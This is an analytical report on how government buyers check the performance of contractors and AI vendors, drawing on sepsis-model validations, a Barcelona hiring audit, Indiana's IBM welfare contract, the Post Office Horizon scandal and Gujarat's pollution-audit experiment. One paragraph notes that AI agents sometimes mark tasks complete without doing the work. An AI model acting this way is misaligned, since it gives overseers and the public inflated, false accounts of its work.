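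Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan, a public university whose hospital used the model, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, reported a result of 0.63, below the range that Epic had reported. Timing seems to explain much of the difference. The researchers had counted only scores produced before sepsis began. When they also included scores from the first three hours afterward, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. However, doctors may already have recognized the illness by the time the model produced those later scores.

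At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 (12 percent) of those patients had sepsis, and the model would have missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis. As with ShotSpotter, the system added fewer cases than it correctly flagged. Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

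Most of the alerts were false partly because sepsis is uncommon. The model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis and 17 percent of patients without it. Among 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis, so the model would flag 22 of those patients and 159 of the others, and 12 percent of its alerts would be right. In a ward where 300 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would flag 99 of them and 119 others, and 45 percent of its alerts would be right. A vendor that tests on a group with many sick patients can therefore truthfully report a higher figure than ordinary hospitals will see. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe four patterns they found in evaluating AI systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America. One is performance claims that collapse once an evaluator considers how common the condition is.

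Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The lack of tuning may account for some of the false alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, but it would also have missed more patients. Changing the threshold can't change the area under the curve, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined the timing of the model's predictions across 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model again scored about 0.62 when only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. When the study also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood test or antibiotics, the model scored 0.47, no better than a coin flip. Its predictions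 seem to have reflected doctors' suspicions as much as the illness itself.

All of these results describe the model's first version, which Epic revised in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022). The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. These changes address the main problems that the Michigan researchers found, so the Michigan figures are a poor guide to the revised model. But each hospital that follows Epic's advice will have a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

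### Job matching in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and compile a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this process for fairness on behalf of Eticas, an AI auditing organization, as part of an EU-funded research project.

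The audit team had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records included the candidate's sex, age, education and country of origin, the salary and sector of the job, and how far the candidate got. Neither the team nor Barcelona Activa knew how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates, or whether the vendor's own fairness tests had found anything, so the team had no vendor figure to compare with its results.

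Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters. The analyst runs a search, TalentClue returns profiles, the analyst chooses a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But analysts shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men for full-time jobs, and 7.4 percent of women and 9.5 percent of men for jobs in the middle salary range, €15,000 to €24,000 a year. In both groups, the rate for women was less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a common US benchmark for possible discrimination. For part-time jobs, the rates were 12.1 percent for women and 11.7 percent for men. In 15 of 20 sectors,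 women's profiles also matched with lower-paying vacancies than men's did.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's output, limited to overall selection rates, would have missed all of this. A test of TalentClue itself would instead compare the candidates it returned with those it left out, but nobody kept a record of the second group. Even a perfect test of the platform would have missed the analysts' unrecorded choice of keywords, how they picked from the profiles they saw, and who was absent from the database. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labor force, but the records contained none. The agency needs to know whether they never registered or someone removed them from the data.

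The audit doesn't show how much of the difference between men and women came from TalentClue, the analysts or the candidates. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24 percent of records didn't include the candidate's gender. Some of the gap in shortlisting could therefore reflect differences in work history that an employer might legitimately consider. This uncertainty limits what the agency could demand of the vendor, but the agency could start recording keywords and excluded candidates without the vendor agreeing to change the software.

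The results also changed from year to year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18 to 9 percent. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved, though nobody knows why. An auditor who examined only one year would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but a small one in 2022.

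Published tests like these are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risks and found that it largely detected poverty, but the report never came out. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. As with the contracting scandals, the published cases can't show how common such problems are.

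### How far the outsourcing evidence carries over

SoundThinking's figures have the same problems as those of the nursing homes and tagging companies. Its error rate left out errors that nobody reported, just as the nursing homes' fall rates left out unreported falls. New York wanted to know about gunfire but its contract counted alerts, much as the tagging companies counted court orders when the ministry wanted to know about people. These problems come from who reports the data and how the contract defines success. Neither depends on whether a person or a machine does the work, so it is reasonable to expect the same problems in AI contracts generally, though not errors of the same size.

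In some ways AI is easier to check than other outsourced services, because an agency can record all of the system's work and repeat it. A benefits agency that uses AI to check documents can keep every document the system received and every answer it gave, at little cost. The agency can then run last month's documents through the system again, or through a competitor's, and compare the answers. It can also test a new version on old cases before any applicant depends on it. A nursing home, by comparison, can't record everything its staff do, and an inspector can't observe last week's care again.

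However, even a complete log helps only if it records the information a tester needs. Chicago had a record of every alert but often not of what police found. Barcelona Activa had five years of results but no list of the candidates whom the searches left out. Rerunning a case also reproduces only the machine's part of the work, so it won't show whether a caseworker noticed a misread pay slip or whether nurses had started ignoring sepsis alerts because most were false. Someone also still has to establish the right answer, which is easy when the system reads a printed pay slip but may be impossible when it reports a loud bang at night.

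AI is also harder to check because a vendor can replace a model overnight for every case at once, and may not tell the buyer. A contractor's workforce usually changes a few people at a time, so last year's inspection is still some guide to this year's service. A model update can raise average accuracy while making the system worse at a task that one agency relies on.

Performance can also drift when the model stays the same. Suppose the document checker reads 97 percent of documents correctly until a large employer, whose pay slips make up a tenth of the total, changes their layout. If the checker then misreads four in ten of those slips, its overall accuracy falls to about 93 percent. If this happens in December, the average for the year is still 96.7 percent, which the vendor can round to 97 percent in its report.

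Standard tests, or benchmarks, also become less useful as their questions end up in the data that developers use for training, or as every leading model gets close to full marks. A high score on an old benchmark may then be weak evidence of a new model's ability, and a buyer can't use it to choose between products. The agency's own test cases stay useful longer as long as it keeps them private and continues to add new ones, which it can do more easily than most outside testers.

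An average can also hide how unreliable a system is on individual cases. An accuracy of 97 percent could mean that the system always misreads the same 3 percent of pay slips, or that it has a 3 percent chance of misreading any slip on each attempt. In the second case, it has about an 86 percent chance of reading a given slip correctly five times in a row, so two benefits applicants with nearly identical pay slips could get different results. Human contractors are inconsistent too, but buyers may be less prepared for inconsistency in software because people tend to expect software to give the same answer every time.

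Public bodies are also beginning to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These agents sometimes pass the check that marks a task as complete without doing the work. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of benefits claims might mark them as reviewed without opening the documents. The Cornwall employees who altered Serco's records did something similar, but they had to change the entries one at a time, and their employer could question them afterward. An agent could do it across thousands of cases before anyone checked. A vendor that counts the tasks its agent marked as complete could therefore report a badly inflated figure in good faith, and a public buyer would find out only by checking some of the finished work itself.

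## What a buyer's own monitoring staff are worth, and what happens without them

A public buyer's monitoring capacity is the staff, skills, data access, money and authority it has to check a vendor's performance and act on what it finds. Most governments have some of these, but a buyer that lacks one may get little use out of the rest.

Suppose the benefits agency doubts its vendor's 97 percent accuracy figure. Agency staff should have written into the contract that accuracy covers every document received, including those the system hands back to caseworkers. They also have to draw a sample and score it, which includes settling disagreements about smudged pay slips. Even a skilled data scientist can't do this without the system's answer for each document, and the vendor may hold the logs that contain those answers. If the test finds 87 percent accuracy, an official must be able to withhold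 payment, suspend the system or refuse to renew the contract.

Some useful data never passes through the vendor's computers. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, advises governments to keep handling residents' complaints themselves when they hire private firms, because handing over the complaints also means losing information about the firm's work. For the benefits agency, that means keeping appeals and the applicant phone line in-house.

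Officials may also have authority they don't use. Girth (2014), in *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability*, surveyed U.S. local government managers about penalizing contractors for unsatisfactory work. The managers had powerful sanctions available, but imposing them was burdensome, some managers were unwilling to use their discretion, and some organizations depended too heavily on the underperforming contractor. An agency that could no longer process applications without its vendor's system would have the same difficulty penalizing that vendor.

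### How closely local governments watch their contractors

Contract management in most cities is a back-office job, according to the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *How Cities Can Improve Procurement*. Staff process invoices and change orders, pay little attention to quality, and often renew contracts at the last minute without considering how well the contractor performed. The lab's later guide, *Orienting Towards Outcomes* (2025), warns that even regular meetings can turn into one-sided reports from the vendor.

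Trevor Brown and Matthew Potoski studied which governments do more to manage their contracts. *Contract-Management Capacity in Municipal and County Governments* (2003) divides the work into three stages: deciding whether to contract, choosing and negotiating with a contractor, and evaluating what the contractor delivers. *Managing contract performance* (2003) uses a 1997 ICMA survey of cities and counties to examine how governments respond when a contract is risky, for example because the service is hard to measure. Governments with riskier contracts used a wider variety of monitoring techniques. This suggests that managers tend to know where trouble is likely, although a survey of what governments do can't show whether the extra monitoring worked.

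Governments also responded to the risk by keeping some of the work in-house. In *Transaction Costs and Institutional Explanations for Government Service Production Decisions*, Brown and Potoski found that local governments were more likely to produce a service themselves, or jointly with a contractor, when it was hard to measure. Joint production makes monitoring easier because the government keeps employees who know the work and can compare their own results with the contractor's. A benefits agency could do the same by having caseworkers read a share of documents without the AI system's help.

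More recent surveys are less encouraging. *Contract Management Capacity Breakdown?* (Joaquin and Greitens, 2012) followed 537 local governments from 1997 to 2007 and found that some aspects of their contract management capacity had declined while they continued to contract out highly complex services. *Results of ICMA's 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey* (Warner and Aldag, 2018) reports that the share of responding governments that evaluated their private contracts fell from 47 percent in 2002 to 45 percent in 2007, 37 percent in 2012 and 25 percent in 2017.

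Among the 562 governments that described their techniques in 2017, 73 percent monitored complaints, 68 percent observed the work in the field and 58 percent analyzed data or records. Only 26 percent penalized contractors for failing to comply. That is about 146 of the roughly 2,300 governments that answered the survey's question about evaluation, though others may have imposed penalties without evaluating their contracts systematically. The survey's response rate was just 17 percent, according to ICMA's *Local Government & Alternative Service Delivery 2017*, and different governments answered each time, so the size of the decline is uncertain. All of these surveys predate the recent rush to buy AI, which is harder to check by watching someone work.

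### What better buyers achieve

The value of a competent buyer is hard to measure because competent buyers tend to get the hardest jobs. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) describes a large survey of US federal staff in which employees at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated their own units' work most highly, while employees at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department gave the lowest ratings. But contracts at NASA and the nuclear regulator had longer delays and larger cost overruns than those at the other two. A simple comparison of the agencies would therefore give the misleading impression that competence makes contracts go worse.

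Decarolis and colleagues examined 122,533 completed federal contracts for services and public works from 2010 to 2015, managed by 96 bureaus within 23 agencies. They measured each bureau's competence by its employees' average answer to the question "How would you rate the overall quality of work done by your work unit?" To find changes in competence unrelated to the difficulty of the contracts, they used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar employees. These deaths disrupt a bureau at a time nobody chose, so if its contracts then go worse, their difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

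By this method, a one standard deviation increase in competence, a typical difference between bureaus, reduced delays by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent, and the number of renegotiations by about half. The average contract ran 242 days late and $360,000 over its original price, so the improvement would save an average of about eight weeks and $104,000 per contract, although about half of all contracts had neither kind of overrun. If every bureau were as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which is in the top tenth, cost overruns would fall by an estimated $2.6 billion a year.

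These effects should be treated with some caution because they are around ten times as large as those from a simple comparison. The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. Competence is measured by employees' opinions of their whole bureau, not by a test of its buying staff. Decarolis and colleagues found signs that cooperation between employees mattered more than skills or incentives. This is plausible for AI contracts, which require the different knowledge of data scientists, lawyers and caseworkers.

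In *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (2014), Patrick Warren studied the number of buying staff instead. A contracting officer with more contracts to write has less time for each, and may leave out situations that the government and the contractor will later have to argue about. But agencies hire more officers when their contracts get harder, so a simple comparison would be misleading here too. Warren therefore used retirements. Federal employees tend to retire when they qualify for a full pension, whatever contracts their office is writing, and those who stay have to take on the work.

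Warren's sample covers about 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. An earlier version of the research, *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012), estimates what would happen if an office had 10 percent more contracting officers.

| Outcome | Usual level | Estimated change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to full competition | 40% of contracts | Up 4 points | Yes |
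| Firm fixed price | 85% of contracts | Up 1 point | No |
| Service contract modified later | 43% of service contracts | Down 2.5 points | Borderline |
| Contract terminated | Under 1% of contracts | Down 0.4 points | Yes |
| Final cost | $2.4 million on average | Down 2 to 4% | No |

The results for competition and terminations are the strongest. Warren and Huff calculated that an average agency could hire 44 more officers at $150,000 a year each and save about $15.5 million over 11 years after paying for them, but the estimated effect on cost is too imprecise to rule out no saving. They also examined 4.6 million defense contracts and found that busier officers again used less competition and wrote contracts that needed more renegotiation. However, busier defense officers used more fixed-price contracts, while busier civilian officers used fewer.

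Neither study measured whether the government got a good service. They measured delay, cost and the form of the contract, and probably few of the purchases involved AI. They also treated contract modifications as a sign of trouble, which may be wrong for an AI system. If the benefits agency discovers that the document checker misreads handwritten pay slips, it should probably change the contract. The studies better support the narrower claim that a buyer's staff affect how contracts turn out, even when the law, the market and the type of purchase are the same.

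### Federal agencies buying AI

Officials from all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2026 review said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The VA team buying the system that helps assess veterans' benefits claims struggled to decide how to compare vendors' offers because it had too little technical expertise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency relies on experts to oversee a vendor's tool for detecting unusual network activity, and a shortage of data scientists and security specialists delayed the work.

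The same five agencies had difficulty choosing methods for testing AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops measurement standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests don't exist because AI services are so varied and complex. An agency therefore needs testers who know the work the system will do, rather than generalists who can only run a standard test. At GSA, staff test new versions of chatbot models partly to decide whether each is worth its price, which is often much higher than the previous version's.

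FEMA bought a generative AI tool to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. Awarding a new contract would have made staff miss their deadlines, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. Because of those limits, they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool's planning features. More experts might have noticed the problem earlier, but they would still have faced the same deadlines and contract limits. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

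Maven, the military imagery program whose early contracts lacked requirements that officials could enforce, is a more hopeful case. It brought together computer scientists, software engineers, testers, security experts and product managers, and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. Maven had far more money and a higher priority than most AI purchases, so a benefits office might struggle to copy it. The Army also showed the value of being able to reject a vendor's proposal when it turned down one to charge about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI in its new combat vehicles, which would have come to more than $500 million a year.

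Agencies can also lose what their staff learn. The FEMA employees who told a vendor that its damage model confused different types of dwellings also expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They didn't document the dwelling problem, and the agency extended its use of the vendor for another year. Colleagues elsewhere in the country who used the same contract might have had to rediscover it. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to figure out on their own how to buy AI.

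Federal technical staffing has changed a lot since GAO began this review in late 2024. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped other agencies buy and build software. The federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 people that year. In December 2025 the government announced Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. These numbers don't show how many of the people who left could have tested an AI system, or whether the new recruits will work on contracts. Recruits on two-year terms may also leave before a contract they monitor comes up for renewal.

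The White House has directed agencies to consolidate more of their buying in GSA. This could make good use of scarce specialists, since one team can negotiate terms for all of them. But specialists at GSA won't know which pay slips a benefits office finds hardest to read, and the FEMA example shows that a shared contract can leave out a test that one agency needs.

### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

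Indiana received regular performance figures on its ten-year benefits contract with IBM, but the service still went badly wrong. Before the contract, applicants for food stamps, Medicaid or cash assistance usually dealt with a caseworker at a county office. Under the contract, signed in December 2006, IBM and its partners replaced much of this with call centers, online applications and a central office that scanned documents. About 1,500 state employees moved to jobs with ACS, IBM's main subcontractor. The new system started in pilot counties in October 2007 and covered 59 of the state's 92 counties by mid-2008.

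Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that documents went missing, callers waited a long time, and the system treated a missing signature or a missed phone call as a "failure to cooperate", for which applicants could lose their benefits. Omega Young, of Evansville, missed an appointment about her Medicaid because she was in the hospital with cancer, and the state cut off her coverage. She died in March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. Indiana denied more than a million applications over three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. By Eubanks's account, the state's combined error rate for food stamps rose from 5.9 percent to 19.4 percent between 2006 and 2008, mostly because it wrongly turned people away.

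The contract included indicators for how quickly IBM processed applications, and IBM consistently missed some of them. But even good scores would have been weak evidence that the decisions were right. Suppose 100 applications are due for a decision this week and 30 of them lack a document. If workers keep those 30 open while they look for the documents, they decide 70 percent on time. If they deny all 30 for failure to cooperate and tell the applicants to start again, they decide 100 percent on time. Eubanks argues that the contract encouraged workers to close cases this way. Like the job-training agencies that chose when to close a trainee's file, they could improve the figure without entering anything false.

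In 2009 Indiana demanded a plan for correcting the problems, and later that year it announced that it was ending the contract. By then it had paid IBM about $437 million. Each side sued the other. IBM blamed some of the delays on the recession and the 2008 floods, which had greatly increased the number of people applying for help.

The courts disagreed about how to judge IBM's performance. In 2012 a trial judge found that IBM had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract, because the state had received substantial benefits and performance had been improving. The judge wrote, "Neither party deserves to win this case." An appeals court reversed the finding on breach in 2014, and the Indiana Supreme Court also found a material breach in 2016, citing IBM's repeated failure to meet timeliness standards and to help the state achieve the contract's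 stated goals. A lower court later set the state's damages at about $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that result in 2019, almost ten years after Indiana ended the contract.

Indiana had enough authority to end the contract and eventually recover some money, but that didn't help people who had already lost their benefits. It could have learned much more in the pilot counties by having experienced caseworkers reread a sample of denied applications, but many of the people best able to do this now worked for the contractor.

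### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office relied on its vendor's account of a computer system for much longer. The system, Horizon, was accounting software rather than AI. Fujitsu supplied and ran it, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Most branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people who often run them inside a shop. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash should be in the branch. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt and often prosecuted people for theft or false accounting.

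The calculation could be wrong. In 2015, a fault at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, led Horizon to record a single £8,000 transfer four times, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000. An outsider looking only at the accounts could not tell this from theft. Fujitsu held most of the evidence that could settle the matter, such as detailed transaction logs and a list of known software errors. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for the logs, and its contract limited how many requests it could make without paying extra.

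For years the Post Office told subpostmasters, courts and the public that Horizon was reliable, and it used evidence from Fujitsu's employees to support prosecutions. It also falsely denied that Fujitsu's engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. English courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so a subpostmaster had to cast doubt on a system whose records were held by the vendor and the prosecutor.

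More than 550 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that around 1,000 people had been convicted using Horizon evidence, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, but the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

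The Post Office relied on Fujitsu partly because it lacked the capacity to check disputed cases itself. If its own staff had been able to trace a shortfall through the transaction logs and read the list of known errors, they could have checked many cases before anyone went to court. The Post Office also had no ready replacement for Horizon, and it repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract even after the court judgments, much like the dependent managers in Girth's survey.

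### Whether more staff would have helped

A shortage of skilled staff doesn't fully explain either failure. Indiana's own policy was to replace caseworkers who knew their clients with a system that passed tasks between workers who didn't. An expert tester could have reported that the system was turning away eligible people, but couldn't have fixed the design. The trial judge blamed both "misguided government policy" and IBM's ambition. When Indiana ended the contract, it kept much of the technology but brought back more face-to-face help from local caseworkers, so the way people used the system seems to have mattered at least as much as the software.

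The Post Office had a strong motive not to find out whether Horizon was faulty. In an internal report in August 2010, a senior manager listed reasons for confidence in the system and argued against an independent review. One of the manager's objections was that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and might have to halt its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system. More testers reporting to the same managers might have made little difference.

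Later events support this explanation. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, who reported in 2013 that two software faults had affected 76 branches, though they had so far found no system-wide problem. Within days of the report, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without disclosing faults he knew about. In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte told the Post Office about ways Fujitsu could alter branch data. Despite these warnings from skilled people, the Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and kept defending Horizon in court until 2019.

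A poor contract can also keep good staff from monitoring a vendor well. Indiana's judges disagreed about whether IBM's failures justified ending its contract. FEMA's employees knew what tests they wanted but had no way to require them. In each case, the buyer would have needed its experts before it signed the contract.

Even so, monitoring staff could have helped in some of these cases. Good early evidence of wrongful denials could have given Indiana a reason to stop after the pilot counties, whatever it thought of the policy. Cornwall's health trust, which managed its contract with Serco weakly, could have caught the spreadsheet error if someone had questioned the reports. Extra staff probably help most when the buyer wants to know how the vendor is performing and can still change course. If a bad result would hurt the managers, the buyer also needs to make sure it reaches someone they don't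 control.

### Sharing staff between small governments

A town with 5,000 residents is unlikely to hire an AI tester. If a tester cost $150,000 a year, the same as Warren and Huff's rough figure for a contracting officer, 30 towns could share one for $5,000 each. Local governments already share many services. In the 2017 survey, other governments provided 28 percent of local services on average, compared with 20 percent for private firms. Among governments that explained why they cooperated, 78 percent wanted to save money, 63 percent economies of scale and 32 percent technical expertise.

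Sharing works best for tasks that are the same everywhere. One specialist could write a definition of accuracy for a chatbot contract, and 30 towns could use it. If the towns all buy the same product, the specialist could also test each new version once and send everyone the results. The GovAI Coalition's forms and registry are a start, but a shared testing body could do more.

Each town would still have to do some of the work itself. The specialist can't know that one town has an unusual rebate for tenants or that half the residents of another ask their questions in Spanish, so each town would need to supply some test questions and the right answers. It would also need an employee who can read the results and an official willing to act on them. Thirty towns that discover a fault together may have more influence over a vendor than one town, but only if their contracts let them use it.

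Shared arrangements can also be fragile. Warner and Aldag warn that governments can undermine them by focusing only on saving money, and list staff turnover among the things that disrupt cooperation. If the shared tester leaves, 30 towns lose their expert at once. The towns could limit the disruption by keeping the test questions, results and contract terms where they can all use them, and by having at least one other person who knows how to run the tests.

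## Who should choose and pay the independent evaluator

A public buyer that can't test an AI system itself can use an outside evaluator. In many industries, the company being examined chooses and pays the evaluator. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules included some sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in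 a row, and an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose the certificate.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that false reports were common. Auditors attracted clients by being known as lenient and risked losing them by being strict. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

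The regulator agreed to try a different arrangement for two years. The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could neither pick a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
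- Every auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Repeat measurements like these are called backchecks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
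- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants still under the old rules. For airborne particles, these plants' auditors had reported 93 percent of readings within the legal limit, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 41 percent within the limit and 19 percent in that band. Across all eight pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings within the limits, while the backchecks found 56 percent. Auditors had therefore falsely reported compliance for about 29 percent of readings.

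Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, and stricter certification of auditors might have achieved little.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical reading is from the average). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be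 due to chance.

Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was far more likely to threaten them with closure or loss of utilities. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behavior in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

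### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing each one separately would have required more plants, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have done little alone. If auditors had been paid more without backchecks, they could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. Backchecks alone would have left plants free to hire lenient auditors. Random assignment would have helped little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking samples.

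The evidence about individual changes is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, auditors under the new rules immediately reported higher pollution, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. This suggests that the bonus had an effect by itself, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other such plants, which suggests that backchecks can help even when the plant still pays the auditor.

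The same conflict of interest exists in finance, where companies pay agencies to rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. An auditor's reputation can counter this conflict, since some buyers will pay more for a trusted auditor. There was some evidence of this even in Gujarat, but reputation evidently wasn't enough to make reports there reliable.

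### From pollution readings to judgments about AI

A pollution reading is easier to backcheck than a judgment about an AI system. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and backcheckers took samples at the same places in the plant, using the same methods. An AI evaluator has to choose the test cases, decide what counts as an error and often work out the right answers.

How often honest evaluators disagree depends on the task. Two evaluators who separately score the document checker's readings of 200 pay slips might disagree about only two, both smudged. If they scored 200 chatbot answers about tenants' rebates, they might disagree about 30, because some answers are correct but incomplete. One evaluator could then report an accuracy several percentage points higher than the other's even if both were honest, and a bonus for matching the backcheck would partly reward luck. An agency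 could first measure how often evaluators with no stake in the result disagree, and then look for evaluators whose differences from the backcheck are unusually large or always favor the vendor.

A bonus for accuracy also gives evaluators a reason to neglect work that the bonus doesn't reward, a problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to advise plants on reducing pollution, but their bonus depended only on the accuracy of their readings. Similarly, an evaluator who earns more for estimating an AI system's error rate accurately may spend little time finding out why the system misreads handwritten slips.

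In other ways, AI is easier to backcheck than pollution. A second evaluator can score exactly the same documents and answers as the first, while a plant's pollution can change in the days between an audit and a backcheck. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a vendor that recognizes a test could have its staff correct the system's answers before sending them back. An agency can make the test harder to recognize by mixing the test documents into an ordinary month's work.

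### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk through. Its customers include stadiums, hospitals and schools, many of them public buyers. Its best-known outside test came from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. In March 2022 the center published a report giving the scanner 2.84 out of 3, and Evolv described the center as "a trusted, fully independent third party".

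A private version of the report gave the scanner only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which it had missed in 42 percent of 24 walkthroughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Emails showed that an Evolv employee had marked several passages for deletion, including a statement that knives "were not consistently detected", and those passages did not appear in the public report.

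The security research firm IPVM had obtained the private report and the emails through a public records request. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes more than 1,000 pages of documents. A draft agreement named Evolv as the test's sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two of the center's luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and sent the final version the day before the test, and the report went through at least 14 drafts. IPVM had long criticized Evolv, which had refused to let it test the scanner, but IPVM's account relies mainly on the emails and drafts.

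The choice of criteria could have raised the score even if nobody had edited the report. IPVM found that the criteria gave more weight to features such as working lights and a connection icon than to detecting weapons. If a scanner scored 3 on nine equally weighted criteria and 1.3 on a tenth, its average would be 2.83. A school that saw only the average wouldn't know whether the low score was for working lights or for detecting knives.

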